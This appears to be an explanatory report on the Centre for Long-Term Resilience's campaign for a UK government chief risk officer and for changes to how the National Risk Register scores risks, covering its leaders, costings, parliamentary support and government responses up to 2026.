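# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's leadership on UK government risk management

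## The people who led the work and the system they wanted to change

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent, non-profit think tank in London. It advises governments, especially the British government, on preventing extreme risks and coping with those that occur. CLTR defines extreme risks on its *About* page as "high impact threats with global reach". Its examples include a pandemic, whether natural or engineered with the help of AI, and a major accident from the use of AI in critical national infrastructure. The term covers global catastrophic risks, which could do grave damage across the world, and existential risks, which could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also fit the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them.

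Parliamentarians have used the term "extreme risk" more loosely. A House of Lords committee noted in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the term had no single accepted definition. The committee defined extreme risks as high-impact events that would cause widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives, at global, national or even regional level. A long blackout confined to Britain could therefore count as an extreme risk under the committee's definition but not under CLTR's.

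CLTR has programmes on AI, on biosecurity (protection against natural pandemics, laboratory leaks and bioweapons) and on risk management. AI and biology are sources of danger, while risk management concerns how government deals with danger from any source: who looks for risks, who judges how bad they are, who must prepare, and who checks the preparations. In 2021 and 2022 CLTR presented the three programmes as equals. By 2025 the emphasis had moved a little. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Appointment of Director of Operations* (2025), a brief for candidates, presents AI and biosecurity as the two areas of focus and risk management as something CLTR "also" does to build resilience. Another page of the brief lists all three side by side, so the change of wording may not amount to much.

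The company behind CLTR, Alpenglow Group Limited, dates from 11 November 2019, some weeks before the first reports of Covid-19. The pandemic gave the organisation an audience but did not prompt its creation. CLTR itself used the name Alpenglow at first, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. CLTR says it was founded because immediate political issues keep drawing policymakers away from long-term ones: "Prioritising the urgent over the important is a permanent feature of modern government."

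The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) stayed very small for two years. When it advertised for someone to run its risk management work (*Head of Risk Management Policy*, 2021), it had only just raised the money for its first full-time staff beyond the founding team, and it expected to grow to six people. By the end of November 2024 it had 15 employees, seven more than a year before, and by May 2025 it had a team of 17 and an annual budget of £3.5 million.

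That money comes from philanthropic grants. By June 2022, CLTR had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to the EA Forum. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. CLTR lists some of the movement's ideas among its influences, along with the academic study of catastrophic risk and good practice in private companies. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records that in August 2024 the grant-maker recommended £4 million over three years and promised to match other donations up to a further £3 million. Even without the matching, that is about £1.3 million a year, more than a third of the 2025 budget. Open Philanthropy filed the grant under AI and biosecurity, but it is for general support, so CLTR's leaders can decide how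 much to spend on risk management.

### The founders and James Ginns

Angus Mercer, co-founder and chief executive, trained as a lawyer. He then helped run a London public affairs consultancy, where his clients included the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, before joining the Department for International Development, then the ministry for overseas aid. He was its Head of External Affairs and also worked in the Secretary of State's office as a policy adviser and speechwriter, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre with which both founders were affiliated. The official register's record, Companies House's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, lists him as a director from the day the company began. He was still chief executive in May 2025, when he wrote to candidates that he had led CLTR for five years.

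Sophie Dannreuther, the other co-founder, had worked in seven civil service departments, most recently as a strategy consultant at the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the other departments. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, she also helped found HIPE, a network that used data and evidence to help civil servants have more impact through their careers. At CLTR she led work on how institutions make decisions and how to communicate extreme risks, as well as relations with academics. She joined the company's board on 18 December 2020, more than a year after Mercer, although CLTR has always counted her as a founder.

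Dannreuther's role changed twice. By May 2024 the *Our Team* page of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) gave her title as "Founder, Director & Head of External Affairs", a role closer to advocacy than to policy design. On 31 December 2024 she ceased to be a director of the company and one of the people with legal control over it. Gabriella Overödder, CLTR's chief of staff, had taken up both positions on 20 November. These dates come from company filings listed in Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*. The filings show when Dannreuther's legal responsibility for CLTR ended, but not when she stopped working there, since she could have left the board and kept her job.

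James Ginns, by contrast, spent most of his career at Cathay Pacific, the Hong Kong airline. He studied at Oxford and joined the Swire business group in 1991, according to Breaking Travel News' *Ginns to lead Cathay Pacific operations in Europe*. His posts at Cathay Pacific included director of service delivery, regional general manager for Europe and chief risk officer. A chief risk officer is the senior person who oversees risk across an organisation and holds the managers who own each risk to account. He had also managed a United Nations centre for Vietnamese refugees in Hong Kong and advised the Mekong Club, a non-profit there.

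The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) hired James Ginns in the spring of 2022. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, was due to start in March of that year, and CLTR announced Ginns's appointment a month after she arrived, in *CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*. He held that title, and later that of director. According to the advertisement for the post, the postholder would spend about 40 per cent of their time developing policy, 55 per cent on advocacy to ministers and officials (private advice notes, meetings, crisis simulations, articles) and the rest on CLTR's strategy. CLTR wanted someone with expertise in how the British state identifies and manages extreme risks, and ideally a good network in the field. The career history it published for Ginns included no jobs in Whitehall, but at a large company exposed to accidents and shocks he had done the kind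 of job that CLTR would urge the government to create.

Some of the best-known contributors to CLTR's proposals were never on its staff list. The philosopher Toby Ord, first among the eleven authors of Ord, Mercer and colleagues' *Future Proof* (2021), CLTR's first report, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a later paper on the government's planned resilience strategy, lists Ord under Oxford and only Mercer under CLTR. Sam Hilton, another author of the 2021 report, helped coordinate a cross-party group of parliamentarians on future generations. Neither Ord nor Hilton appears on CLTR's 2024 staff page or in its register of directors. Other authors are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. Whittlestone wrote for the report as a Cambridge researcher and joined CLTR the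 next year. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, sat on CLTR's board when the report came out and by 2024 ran its biosecurity programme.

### How the government assessed national risk

When Mercer and Dannreuther began, the British system centred on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, oversaw a new edition every two years. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks, malicious and accidental, at home and abroad. Some were acute risks, such as floods or terrorist attacks, which are distinct events that may need an emergency response. Others were chronic risks, such as growing antibiotic resistance, which gradually erode the economy, society or security. After each edition the government published a shorter public version, the National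 Risk Register (NRR), which first appeared in 2008.

The House of Lords committee described how a risk got into the assessment. Each department looked for risks in its own field; the environment ministry, for example, looked for environmental risks. For each risk, the department wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event that planners could work from. It consulted experts, other departments, the intelligence services and industry while writing the scenario. Expert groups convened by the secretariat then challenged the scenario and returned it to the department, which filled in a standard assessment. The department's chief scientific adviser reviewed the assessment, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser and committees of officials and ministers signed off the full set of assessments.

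The reasonable worst-case scenario is a planning tool, not a forecast. It lies between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one, and the committee called the choice of that point a subjective judgement. If the department picks a mild scenario, everyone who relies on it prepares for a mild event, including the Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that base their local plans on the NSRA.

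Every scenario received two scores from one to five, one for likelihood and one for impact, and each extra point meant a tenfold increase. A risk with a likelihood score of four was therefore a thousand times as probable as a risk with a score of one. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives a rare catastrophe (one for likelihood, five for impact) the same expected damage as a frequent nuisance (five and one), which appears to treat rare catastrophes fairly.

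The government's scoring method had two weaknesses in practice. It used a five-point scale, so an event a hundred times worse than the minimum for a five still scored only five. The likelihood score also covered only the next two years, which made rare catastrophes easy to put aside. A catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any given year has about a 2 per cent chance of happening within two years, but nearly a 40 per cent chance within fifty. CLTR's case depends on the longer period, because it claims that people now alive will probably face something worse than Covid-19. The Lords committee reached a similar verdict, finding that the method was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks and failed to account for chronic risks and for risks that set off others.

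Each risk in the assessment was assigned to a lead government department, which had to plan for it and respond to it with support from other departments and the Cabinet Office. The department's minister was accountable for its preparations, but it is less clear to whom. The committee named the Cabinet Office and, "arguably", the Prime Minister. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat played what its director, Roger Hargreaves, called a "refereeing role", but it had no power to interrogate a department's plans or formally audit its preparations. A department could therefore choose the scenario, write the plan and be the main judge of whether the plan was good enough. CLTR's early proposals sought to separate these jobs using the three lines model, which is borrowed from private companies.

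### The estimate of 100 deaths

The 2017 National Risk Register contains the best-known example of what could go wrong. Government planners estimated that an outbreak of a new infectious disease other than influenza would cause up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was such a disease, and UK deaths from it passed 100,000 in January 2021, more than a thousand times the planners' upper estimate. On a five-point scale where each point means ten times the damage, that is an error of three points if deaths alone set the score.

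The register contained planning scenarios rather than predictions. Even so, a reasonable worst case is supposed to sit towards the bad end of what might happen, so reality should seldom exceed it, and hardly ever by three orders of magnitude. The government had ranked pandemics in the highest tier of security risks for a decade, and before 2020 other countries admired the British approach to risk. The problem was the scenario that officials chose for diseases other than influenza.

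The Lords committee based its judgement on more than the system's worst estimate, which would make any system look bad in hindsight. It heard 85 witnesses over 29 sessions, read the restricted version of the NSRA, and concluded that the assessment was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". Nelson, then on CLTR's board, told the committee that the technologies needed to engineer a biological weapon were "rapidly progressing". If she was right, a method that relies on past outbreaks will do worse over time.

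If the 2017 estimate went through the same steps that the committee described four years later, then outside experts, a departmental scientist, the government's chief scientist and ministers all had a chance to question it. It is not clear that another scientific review would have caught the problem. None of those reviewers had the ongoing job of challenging a department's assumptions, testing its plans against a worse scenario and reporting the result to someone who could make the department act.

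## The proposal for a government chief risk officer

CLTR wanted someone to provide that kind of challenge full-time. In *Future Proof* (June 2021), Ord and colleagues proposed that Whitehall adopt the three lines model. The first line owns the risk and manages it day to day. The second line oversees the owners and can press them to do better. The third line checks the work of both and reports to someone else.

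### The three lines in Whitehall

Departments would form the first line, keeping responsibility for their risks, and their ministers would stay accountable for them. Ord and colleagues thought departments already managed ordinary risks quite well but extreme ones much less well, so they wanted to add Risk Ownership Units, groups of two to six civil servants inside the departments best placed to manage particular extreme risks. A unit in the business and energy ministry, for example, would work on protecting the electricity grid from solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and cyberattacks. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021) listed eight units, covering AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. Ord insisted that the units belong fully to their departments,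 presumably because colleagues would treat a unit run from the centre of government as a team of inspectors.

The second line would be an Office of Risk Management under a chief risk officer. The officer would assign each risk to a minister, hold that minister to account for the response, and make sure departments' plans were adequate. The office would also run regular vulnerability assessments to determine how exposed the country is to a risk, given its existing protections and capacity to respond. Two risks with the same likelihood and impact can need very different amounts of work if the country has a tested plan for one and nothing for the other.

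Ord wanted the officer to be very senior, with vocal support from politicians and from the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service. He was less clear about where the office should sit. His paper describes it as "ideally" an extension of the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat and also "ideally" a non-departmental public body, which works at arm's length from ministers. A Cabinet Office unit would have better access to the Prime Minister, while a public body would have more independence, and it is hard to see how one office could have both.

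The third line would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, which CLTR later called the National Resilience Institute. It would be outside government and answer to Parliament, ideally with an endowment so that no spending review could cut its budget. Its experts would hold security clearances and assess extreme risks separately from the NSRA, as an independent institute does in Switzerland. They would also "red-team" departments by attacking their plans to find weak points, and look for extreme risks that no minister was clearly responsible for.

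An Oversight Committee would link the three lines. The chief risk officer would report to its chair as well as to a senior civil servant. Ord and colleagues suggested that either the head of the institute or a parliamentarian could chair the committee. The first option is awkward because the institute would audit the chief risk officer's work, so its head would be judging an official he or she also supervised. A parliamentarian would not have this conflict.

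### What it would cost

The costings come from Ord's evidence to the House of Lords committee on risk. *Three lines of defence* puts the total at £8.26 million a year, with £4.12 million for the structure and £4.14 million for first projects. Ord called the central post a Deputy National Security Adviser for extreme risks. When he published the scheme as a working paper, he renamed the post "Chief Risk Officer" but did not change the costs.

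The £4.12 million would employ 48 people: 24 in the eight departmental units (£2.08 million), 11 in the central office (£999,000) and 13 in the institute (£1.02 million). Ord estimated the cost of the AI Risk Unit, for example, at about £260,000. This covered a head on a salary of £58,800 and two coordinators on £52,075 each, one to deal with the central office and the other with the rest of the department. Pensions, national insurance and office costs raised the cost of the head to about £94,000 and of each coordinator to about £83,000. With two coordinators among its three staff, the unit could commission work and follow it up but could do little of it itself.

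More than half of the money for first projects, £2.19 million, was for AI. It would pay for a six-person body to track progress in AI research and for technical experts to work in government. Another £1.63 million was for defence and cybersecurity, and £318,000 was for biosecurity. Ord described the whole package as a minimum version and did not price some of the most expensive ideas. One was a pool of computing power for AI safety research and other socially useful work, which *Future Proof* later priced at £35 million a year, more than four times the total for everything Ord had priced.

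*Future Proof* also puts the annual cost of the risk management reform at £8.3 million, without explaining that only half of this is for the three lines. The new structure alone would have cost about £4 million a year. The paper also seems to count some of the first projects twice, since it prices them again elsewhere (the red team, for instance, at £800,000).

Either figure is tiny compared with the losses CLTR had in mind. *Future Proof* put the cost of Covid-19 at over £300 billion in 2020 alone. At £8.26 million a year, the scheme would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of a loss on that scale by about one in 36,000. This calculation is too favourable to the proposal, however, because oversight does not stop a pandemic by itself. Departments would have to spend far more on laboratories, stockpiles and spare equipment, and the scheme is worth its price only if the overseers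 can get them to do it.

Ord told the committee that philanthropists in what he called the extreme risks community might contribute around £5 million, and that about 20 experts in that community were interested in working in the new bodies. This support would have made the scheme easier to start, but taking money and staff from the community that proposed it would have made it somewhat harder for an auditor to appear independent.

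### Ginns's case and its weak point

James Ginns made CLTR's case in person on 27 March 2023, in a hearing published as *UK Resilience* (2023) by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses of Parliament. Using a novel pathogen as an example, Ginns said that someone outside the department that owned the risk, with enough power to be effective, should oversee the people responsible for it. He said independent experts who answered to Parliament, possibly to the Joint Committee itself, should then scrutinise both those people and their overseer.

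In 2017, for example, a chief risk officer could have asked health officials why their scenario assumed no more than 100 deaths, and pressed the minister for a better scenario. If the officer had missed the problem too, the institute's biosecurity expert could have told Parliament about it.

Ginns said that with such oversight in place, "we will know that mitigations will be actioned" and can be more confident that they will get funding. The claim about funding is harder to support. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister, had told the House of Lords committee that even a dedicated resilience minister would be starved of funds, because they would lack the rank to make the Prime Minister and the Chancellor pay for something that was not happening instead of something that was. A senior official would probably have the same problem.

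CLTR's scheme gave the chief risk officer a small project fund but no control over departmental budgets. Ginns did want each measure to have an accountable owner and a deadline, which would at least show Parliament who had failed to act. Lord Harris of Haringey, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission and gave evidence beside Ginns, preferred Letwin's idea of a national resilience act, modelled on the Climate Change Act, that would place a legal duty on departments. A legal duty deals more directly with departmental spending. It would also fit well with the three lines, since somebody would have to check that departments complied.

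### Silos, responsibility and reporting lines

Ord and colleagues anticipated the objection that a new risk office would become another silo. They replied that the main problem was a lack of accountability rather than of coordination, and that the Oversight Committee could deal with coordination. They passed over the coordination problem too quickly. Witnesses had told the Lords committee that departments planned separately for risks that affected all of them, and one complained that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat could encourage departments to work together but could not compel them. A better reply is that the chief risk officer would also improve coordination by assigning responsibilities, and could, for example, give the education department its share of the pandemic plan.

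Ministers also worried that a chief risk officer would blur responsibility. If a central official is in charge of risk, departments may feel less need to manage it themselves. In a joint paper written after the Lords report, Ord and colleagues answered that the officer would not own any risks or supply expertise on particular ones, "just as a conductor is not expected to moonlight as a soloist". This was a good answer, but *Future Proof* had contributed to the confusion by giving the officer "overall responsibility for risk management across Government" while also keeping ministers accountable for their risks. These roles are compatible only if the officer is accountable for the quality of the oversight and the minister for the risk, which CLTR's early documents could have made much clearer. They also did not explain how a civil servant would hold a minister to account, when civil servants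 normally work for ministers. In practice, the officer would have needed the Prime Minister's backing.

Lord Harris's doubts about reporting lines concerned an existing post. The government's new head of resilience answered to both the deputy national security adviser and the head of strategy in the Cabinet Office, and Harris said that a dual reporting line "never inspires confidence". He asked the committee to imagine someone in that position trying to get the directors-general of other departments to take the subject seriously. Harris had praised *Future Proof*, but the chief risk officer CLTR proposed would also have had two reporting lines.

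Ord had defended the arrangement by pointing to companies, where, he wrote, a chief risk officer gets much of their authority from reporting both to the chief executive and to the chair of the board's risk committee, who is usually independent. If the chief executive ignores a warning, the officer can take it to someone the chief executive does not control. The head of resilience had no such option because both of her reporting lines stayed inside the government's hierarchy, so Harris's criticism does not apply directly to Ord's proposal. But a company's board can dismiss its chief executive, and Ord's Oversight Committee had no comparable power over the Cabinet Secretary. Without some say in the officer's appointment or removal, the committee might have offered little protection.

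As a lighter option for ministers who did not want a new institute, CLTR suggested extending the remit of the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, to cover the third line. Ord and colleagues thought this would keep the audit function but lose the expertise in extreme risks. That loss would matter, because checking how a department spent its money is quite different from judging whether a pandemic scenario is too mild. But the National Audit Office already had the independence and the link to Parliament that a new institute would have had to establish, and it could have hired a few specialists. It would have replaced only the institute, so the government would still have needed someone to do the chief risk officer's job.

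### Support in Parliament, delay in government

The Lords committee backed a chief risk officer in December 2021, but its proposal differed from CLTR's. It recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, a non-departmental public body headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards for preparedness, monitor departments and audit them. This would put most of the second and third lines of defence in one body, so an officer who set a poor standard would also be responsible for checking whether it worked. In their joint paper, Ord and colleagues welcomed the recommendation but insisted on a clear distinction between the two lines. When Ginns told the Joint Committee in 2023 that the Lords had called for a "national resilience institute", he made the two proposals sound closer than they were.

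The committee's support came partly from people with ties to CLTR. Two of its members, Lord Browne and Lord Rees, had endorsed *Future Proof* during the inquiry, and Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre that both of CLTR's founders were affiliated with. But witnesses from quite different fields, including the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and the chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, also wanted an outside body to hold the government to account, and the committee produced its own design.

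The government replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. Ministers agreed with the principle of stronger accountability and promised "further consideration" of the proposed office and chief risk officer. They wanted to wait for a review of crisis capabilities and for the Covid-19 Inquiry, and they warned against "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk". They also pointed to work in progress, including a plan for a head of the risk management profession at the Treasury. That post is meant to improve the skills and practice of risk managers across government, but it is no substitute for a chief risk officer because it carries no authority over departments' plans for national emergencies.

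A month later, the Government Actuary's Department published a blog post, *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022), comparing the Lords' version of the role with one from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which wanted someone to manage the identification and resolution of system-wide concerns. The post concludes that the officer would not manage any risks in either version. That responsibility would stay with each department's Accounting Officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for its spending. This conclusion undercuts the government's main objection. The actuaries thought that a chief risk officer could help keep attention on the subject, but would not settle how much resilience the country wants or who should pay for it.

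Parliamentarians repeatedly called for a government chief risk officer. According to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*, MPs complained that nobody in government was responsible for forming an overall view of "whole system" risks, which cut across many departments. Ginns said the Joint Committee had also called for a chief risk officer. When the House of Lords (2023) debated its committee's report on 12 January, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said the government had been "shy" about independent challenge, and another member, Viscount Thurso, repeated the call for a chief risk officer. Lord Browne suggested an independent statutory body like the Climate Change Committee. The minister replied, in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), that the Cabinet Office now had a Resilience Directorate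 for long-term planning and a separate unit for crises. Both could coordinate departments, but neither was independent of the government.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the position in 2026

The government's decision to wait for the Covid-19 Inquiry postponed the question for almost three years. The Inquiry's first report, Module 1, covered preparedness and made ten recommendations, to which the government responded in January 2025. Three relate directly to CLTR's proposal: a simpler structure for managing civil emergencies, Cabinet Office leadership on those that affect the whole system, and an independent statutory body for preparedness and resilience. The last is similar to CLTR's proposed institute.

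The UK Government (2025) reported in July that it had set up a single ministerial committee on resilience and that the Cabinet Office now co-led planning for each whole-system risk. It kept the lead government departments, arguing that they had the expertise and the relationships with their sectors. These changes gave the centre of government more power than it had in 2021, as CLTR had wanted, but in a different role. A chief risk officer would have checked departments' plans from outside, whereas the Cabinet Office now helps to write them and co-chairs several of the boards that manage the most serious risks. It therefore partly owns the risks it is supposed to oversee.

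The government rejected the statutory body. It agreed that it needed more independent scrutiny but said this did not require a new institution, since the National Audit Office, the Public Accounts Committee and expert groups already provided some. It added panels of experts, each with a chair from outside government, to examine preparedness for whole-system risks one at a time. The panels would read documents and interview officials, and the government would publish their findings (except where secrecy prevented it) and the action it had taken.

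This is a real concession to the argument for a third line, and perhaps the closest CLTR has come to getting one. The panels are weaker than the proposed institute in one important way, because the Cabinet Office, whose work they examine, instructs the UK Resilience Academy, the government's training body, to convene them. They also have no statute to protect them if a later government loses interest.

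The panels have also been slow to start. The government had planned for them to begin work in April 2026. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report from that summer, describes a pilot in December 2025 and a full programme still to be launched. The government had also promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish what it expects of lead departments, but it has moved the date to autumn 2026. Red-teaming has made more progress. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the government's internal assessment of all 23 of its capabilities.

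As of summer 2026 the UK had no government chief risk officer and no independent institute of the kind CLTR proposed. The COBR Directorate in the Cabinet Office is responsible for the overall system. The government formed it in 2025 by merging the Resilience Directorate with the crisis unit. In 2023 Ginns had welcomed the separation of the two because urgent work had tended to crowd out long-term work, and the merger may bring that problem back.

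The government has, however, created five posts with a similar name, "Chief Resilience Officer", in Northumbria, Cumbria, Greater Manchester, Suffolk and London. They are part of a programme to strengthen Local Resilience Forums, and recruitment for the last post was still under way in the summer. The officers lead preparations in their own areas and have no authority over Whitehall departments. The programme has a further £3.5 million for 2026/27, compared with the £4.12 million a year that Ord had wanted for all three lines.

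## The 2022 Resilience Framework and the National Risk Register

While CLTR was making the case for a chief risk officer, the Cabinet Office was preparing a wider plan for how the country deals with emergencies. It published the UK Government Resilience Framework on 19 December 2022, with measures running up to 2030. This was less ambitious than ministers had promised: in July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, had envisaged a full strategy and a "fundamental step change" in resilience. When Ginns gave evidence to the Joint Committee in March 2023, its chair complained that the long-awaited strategy had turned out to be a framework, according to the UK Parliament transcript.

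A progress report by the UK Government (2023) describes the new arrangements. A Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office set guidance and encouraged departments to meet standards. The Head also led the Resilience Directorate, which the Cabinet Office had separated from its crisis unit in September 2022, before the Framework came out. A new subcommittee of the National Security Council, the group of senior ministers that deals with security policy, oversaw the programme. Ministers promised Parliament an annual statement on risk and resilience, and Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden gave the first on 4 December 2023.

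Some of these arrangements have since changed. The Prime Minister set up the current single ministerial committee in July 2024, according to the UK Government, and the directorate lasted until the 2025 merger.

In *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published two days after the Framework, Ginns and Dannreuther (2022) called it "a welcome first step". They liked the new posts, the return of national emergency exercises, the planned training academy and the promise of a clear owner for every risk, including complex and catastrophic ones. They were also pleased that ministers had accepted that prevention costs less than response and had promised to track departments' spending on resilience.

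Their first criticism was the lack of a chief risk officer. They thought the Head of Resilience might grow into the role, but only with real powers of oversight. They could not tell where the money for "concentrated investment" would come from, or when. They wanted more attention to extreme risks and a new international forum to deal with them. They also wanted the government to aim at "bouncing forward", or coming out of a crisis stronger. CLTR later gave the Covid-19 vaccine taskforce as an example. Their remaining criticisms concerned how officials assess risks, a process that the next edition of the National Risk Register made much more visible to outsiders.

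### The 2023 register

The register published on 3 August 2023 listed 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020, mostly because the government disclosed more. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) followed the structure of the classified assessment for the first time, and officials withheld information only for specific reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. At the same time, they removed chronic risks because emergency planners mainly need to know about sudden events.

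Officials now assessed accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, but kept the two-year period for malicious risks such as terrorism and cyberattacks. The scores still ran from one to five, but each extra point of likelihood meant roughly a fivefold increase instead of a tenfold one. Likelihood scores ranged from one, for a chance below 0.2 per cent, to five, for a chance above 25 per cent. The impact score combined seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services.

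The register's matrix is a little misleading because it puts risks assessed over two different time periods in the same columns. A terrorist attack with a 5 per cent chance over two years has about a 2.5 per cent chance each year, while a flood with a 5 per cent chance over five years has about a 1 per cent chance each year, yet both can appear in the same column.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) welcomed the new openness and the five-year period, then listed ten areas for improvement. These included AI, which the next section covers, and war between major powers. The register gave an attack on a partner outside NATO the highest likelihood score but only a moderate impact, and published no scores for an attack on a NATO member or on the UK itself. CLTR recognised that secrecy may account for some of the missing scores. It asked what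 would happen if the United States and China fought a long conflict in the South China Sea, or if a hostile state destroyed the pipelines that bring Norwegian gas to Britain.

CLTR also noticed that the 2023 register had dropped a useful feature of the 2020 edition, a short section on what the government was doing about each risk. The 2023 edition described the capabilities a response would require but left out most of the preparations. For example, a hospital manager could learn from it that the country needed scalable testing in a pandemic, but not whether it had any.

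### The method CLTR wanted

CLTR asked for four main changes to the method: longer time horizons, an assessment of vulnerability, joint assessment of linked risks, and a named owner and deadline for each mitigation.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks, perhaps in a separate register. The benefit depends on the type of risk. A disaster with a constant 0.1 per cent chance each year has about a 0.5 per cent chance over five years, which scores two, and about a 2.5 per cent chance over 25 years, which scores three. But almost every other risk would also gain about a point, so the ranking would hardly change, except that risks already scoring five could not rise further.

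The longer horizon matters much more for a growing danger. If the same 0.1 per cent chance doubled every five years, the chance over 25 years would be about 14 per cent, and the score would rise from two to four. CLTR believes the risks from biotechnology and AI are growing, so this is the case it should care about most. The government stopped at five years because officials could assess accidents and hazards over that period with confidence. They could not be as confident in a forecast for 2048, but a rough forecast may still be better than none when a laboratory or a stronger electricity grid takes a decade to build.

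In March 2023, *Response to the Integrated Review Refresh 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's (CLTR's) reply to the government's updated security and foreign policy, called for an "impact:vulnerability matrix" covering acute, chronic and emerging risks. By August, CLTR was describing vulnerability as a complement to likelihood. It wanted assessors to consider where a risk would come from, how fast it would strike, and what protections and plans the country had.

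In a hypothetical example, a failure of a region's water supply and a failure of the national system for distributing medicines each have a 4 per cent chance of happening within five years, and each would cost £5 billion if nobody were prepared. Their likelihood and impact scores are the same, so they sit in the same square of the matrix. However, the water companies have tankers, spare pumps and a plan they rehearsed last year, which would prevent 80 per cent of the damage. The medicine distributors have small stocks and no manual backup, and could prevent only 10 per cent.

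| Invented risk | Chance over five years | Cost if unprepared | Damage prevented | Remaining cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply failure | 4% | £5 billion | 80% | £1 billion | £40 million |
| Medicine distribution failure | 4% | £5 billion | 10% | £4.5 billion | £180 million |

When vulnerability is included, the medicine system is the more urgent problem by a factor of more than four. This calculation works only because the £5 billion figure excludes existing protections. If a department had already accounted for its tankers and plans when it scored the impact, a separate vulnerability score would count them twice. The register's pandemic scenario avoids this because it makes no allowance for successful government measures, but CLTR's responses did not explain how to avoid double counting for other risks. Officials already consider the vulnerability of targets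 when they estimate the likelihood of a malicious attack, so CLTR's proposal would add most for accidents, natural hazards and the consequences of successful attacks.

On linked risks, CLTR asked what would happen if an attack on a NATO member coincided with cyberattacks on Britain's electricity and telephone networks and the release of a biological agent in London. Assessing these risks separately misses two connections between them. One enemy could cause all three, which makes them more likely to happen together than if they were independent. Each would also make the others harder to handle. For example, hospitals cannot properly treat the victims of a biological attack without power.

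Finally, CLTR wanted the register to name the department or team that owned each risk, in addition to the owners and deadlines for mitigations. The government partly met this request that August, when it published a revised list of lead departments. The list did not give owners or deadlines for specific mitigations, such as buying spare pumps.

### The pandemic figures

CLTR's most specific criticism concerned the pandemic scenario. The government said it had made its influenza-based scenario more general after Covid-19. Yet in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the register's online entry, 4 per cent of people with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. CLTR traced both figures to the government's 2011 influenza strategy, and it seems to have been right about their origin. An older official assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), uses the same percentages as upper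 limits in a scenario drawn from past influenza pandemics, and the online entry still describes its scenario as "based on an influenza-like illness".

At these percentages, 40,000 of every million people with symptoms go to hospital and 25,000 die. In the scenario, half the population (about 34 million people) falls ill, 1.34 million go to hospital and up to 840,000 die.

CLTR thought these numbers "appear understated", and quoted the government's modelling group, which wrote in 2018 that it could not rule out a fatality ratio above 2.5 per cent. This is not a strong argument by itself. A reasonable worst case leaves out highly unlikely events by design, and 840,000 deaths is more than eight times the number Covid-19 had caused by January 2021. A higher figure would not move the pandemic on the matrix either, because any event with more than 1,000 deaths gets the top score for fatalities.

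A stronger criticism is that the scenario is too narrow. A virus that put 10 per cent of patients in hospital and killed 1 per cent would cause 100,000 hospital admissions and 10,000 deaths per million cases. That is two and a half times as many admissions as in the official scenario, but fewer than half as many deaths. A health service that had planned around influenza would have too few beds for this less deadly disease. The online entry lists variations, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection, but gives no separate figures for them.

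CLTR wanted officials to supplement the record of past outbreaks with an assessment of what was biologically possible. The government has only partly done this. Its pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission, but the 2025 register kept the same totals for hospital patients and deaths, according to a 2026 UK Government strategy paper. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. But the agency declined to assess "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown future pathogen, because it did not think its method suited "an entirely hypothetical threat". An engineered pathogen, which is the kind that worries CLTR most, would also be hypothetical until someone released it.

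### What the government changed

Two government publications from July 2025 responded to many of the same concerns. The UK Government's *Resilience Action Plan* (2025) describes a classified assessment that officials now update several times a year, with eight standing panels of outside experts to challenge it. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- to long-term risks. A year later, the government published a new register of 95 risks and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026), which explains the register's method.

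| CLTR's request | December 2023 update | 2025 plan and analysis | 2026 register and progress report |
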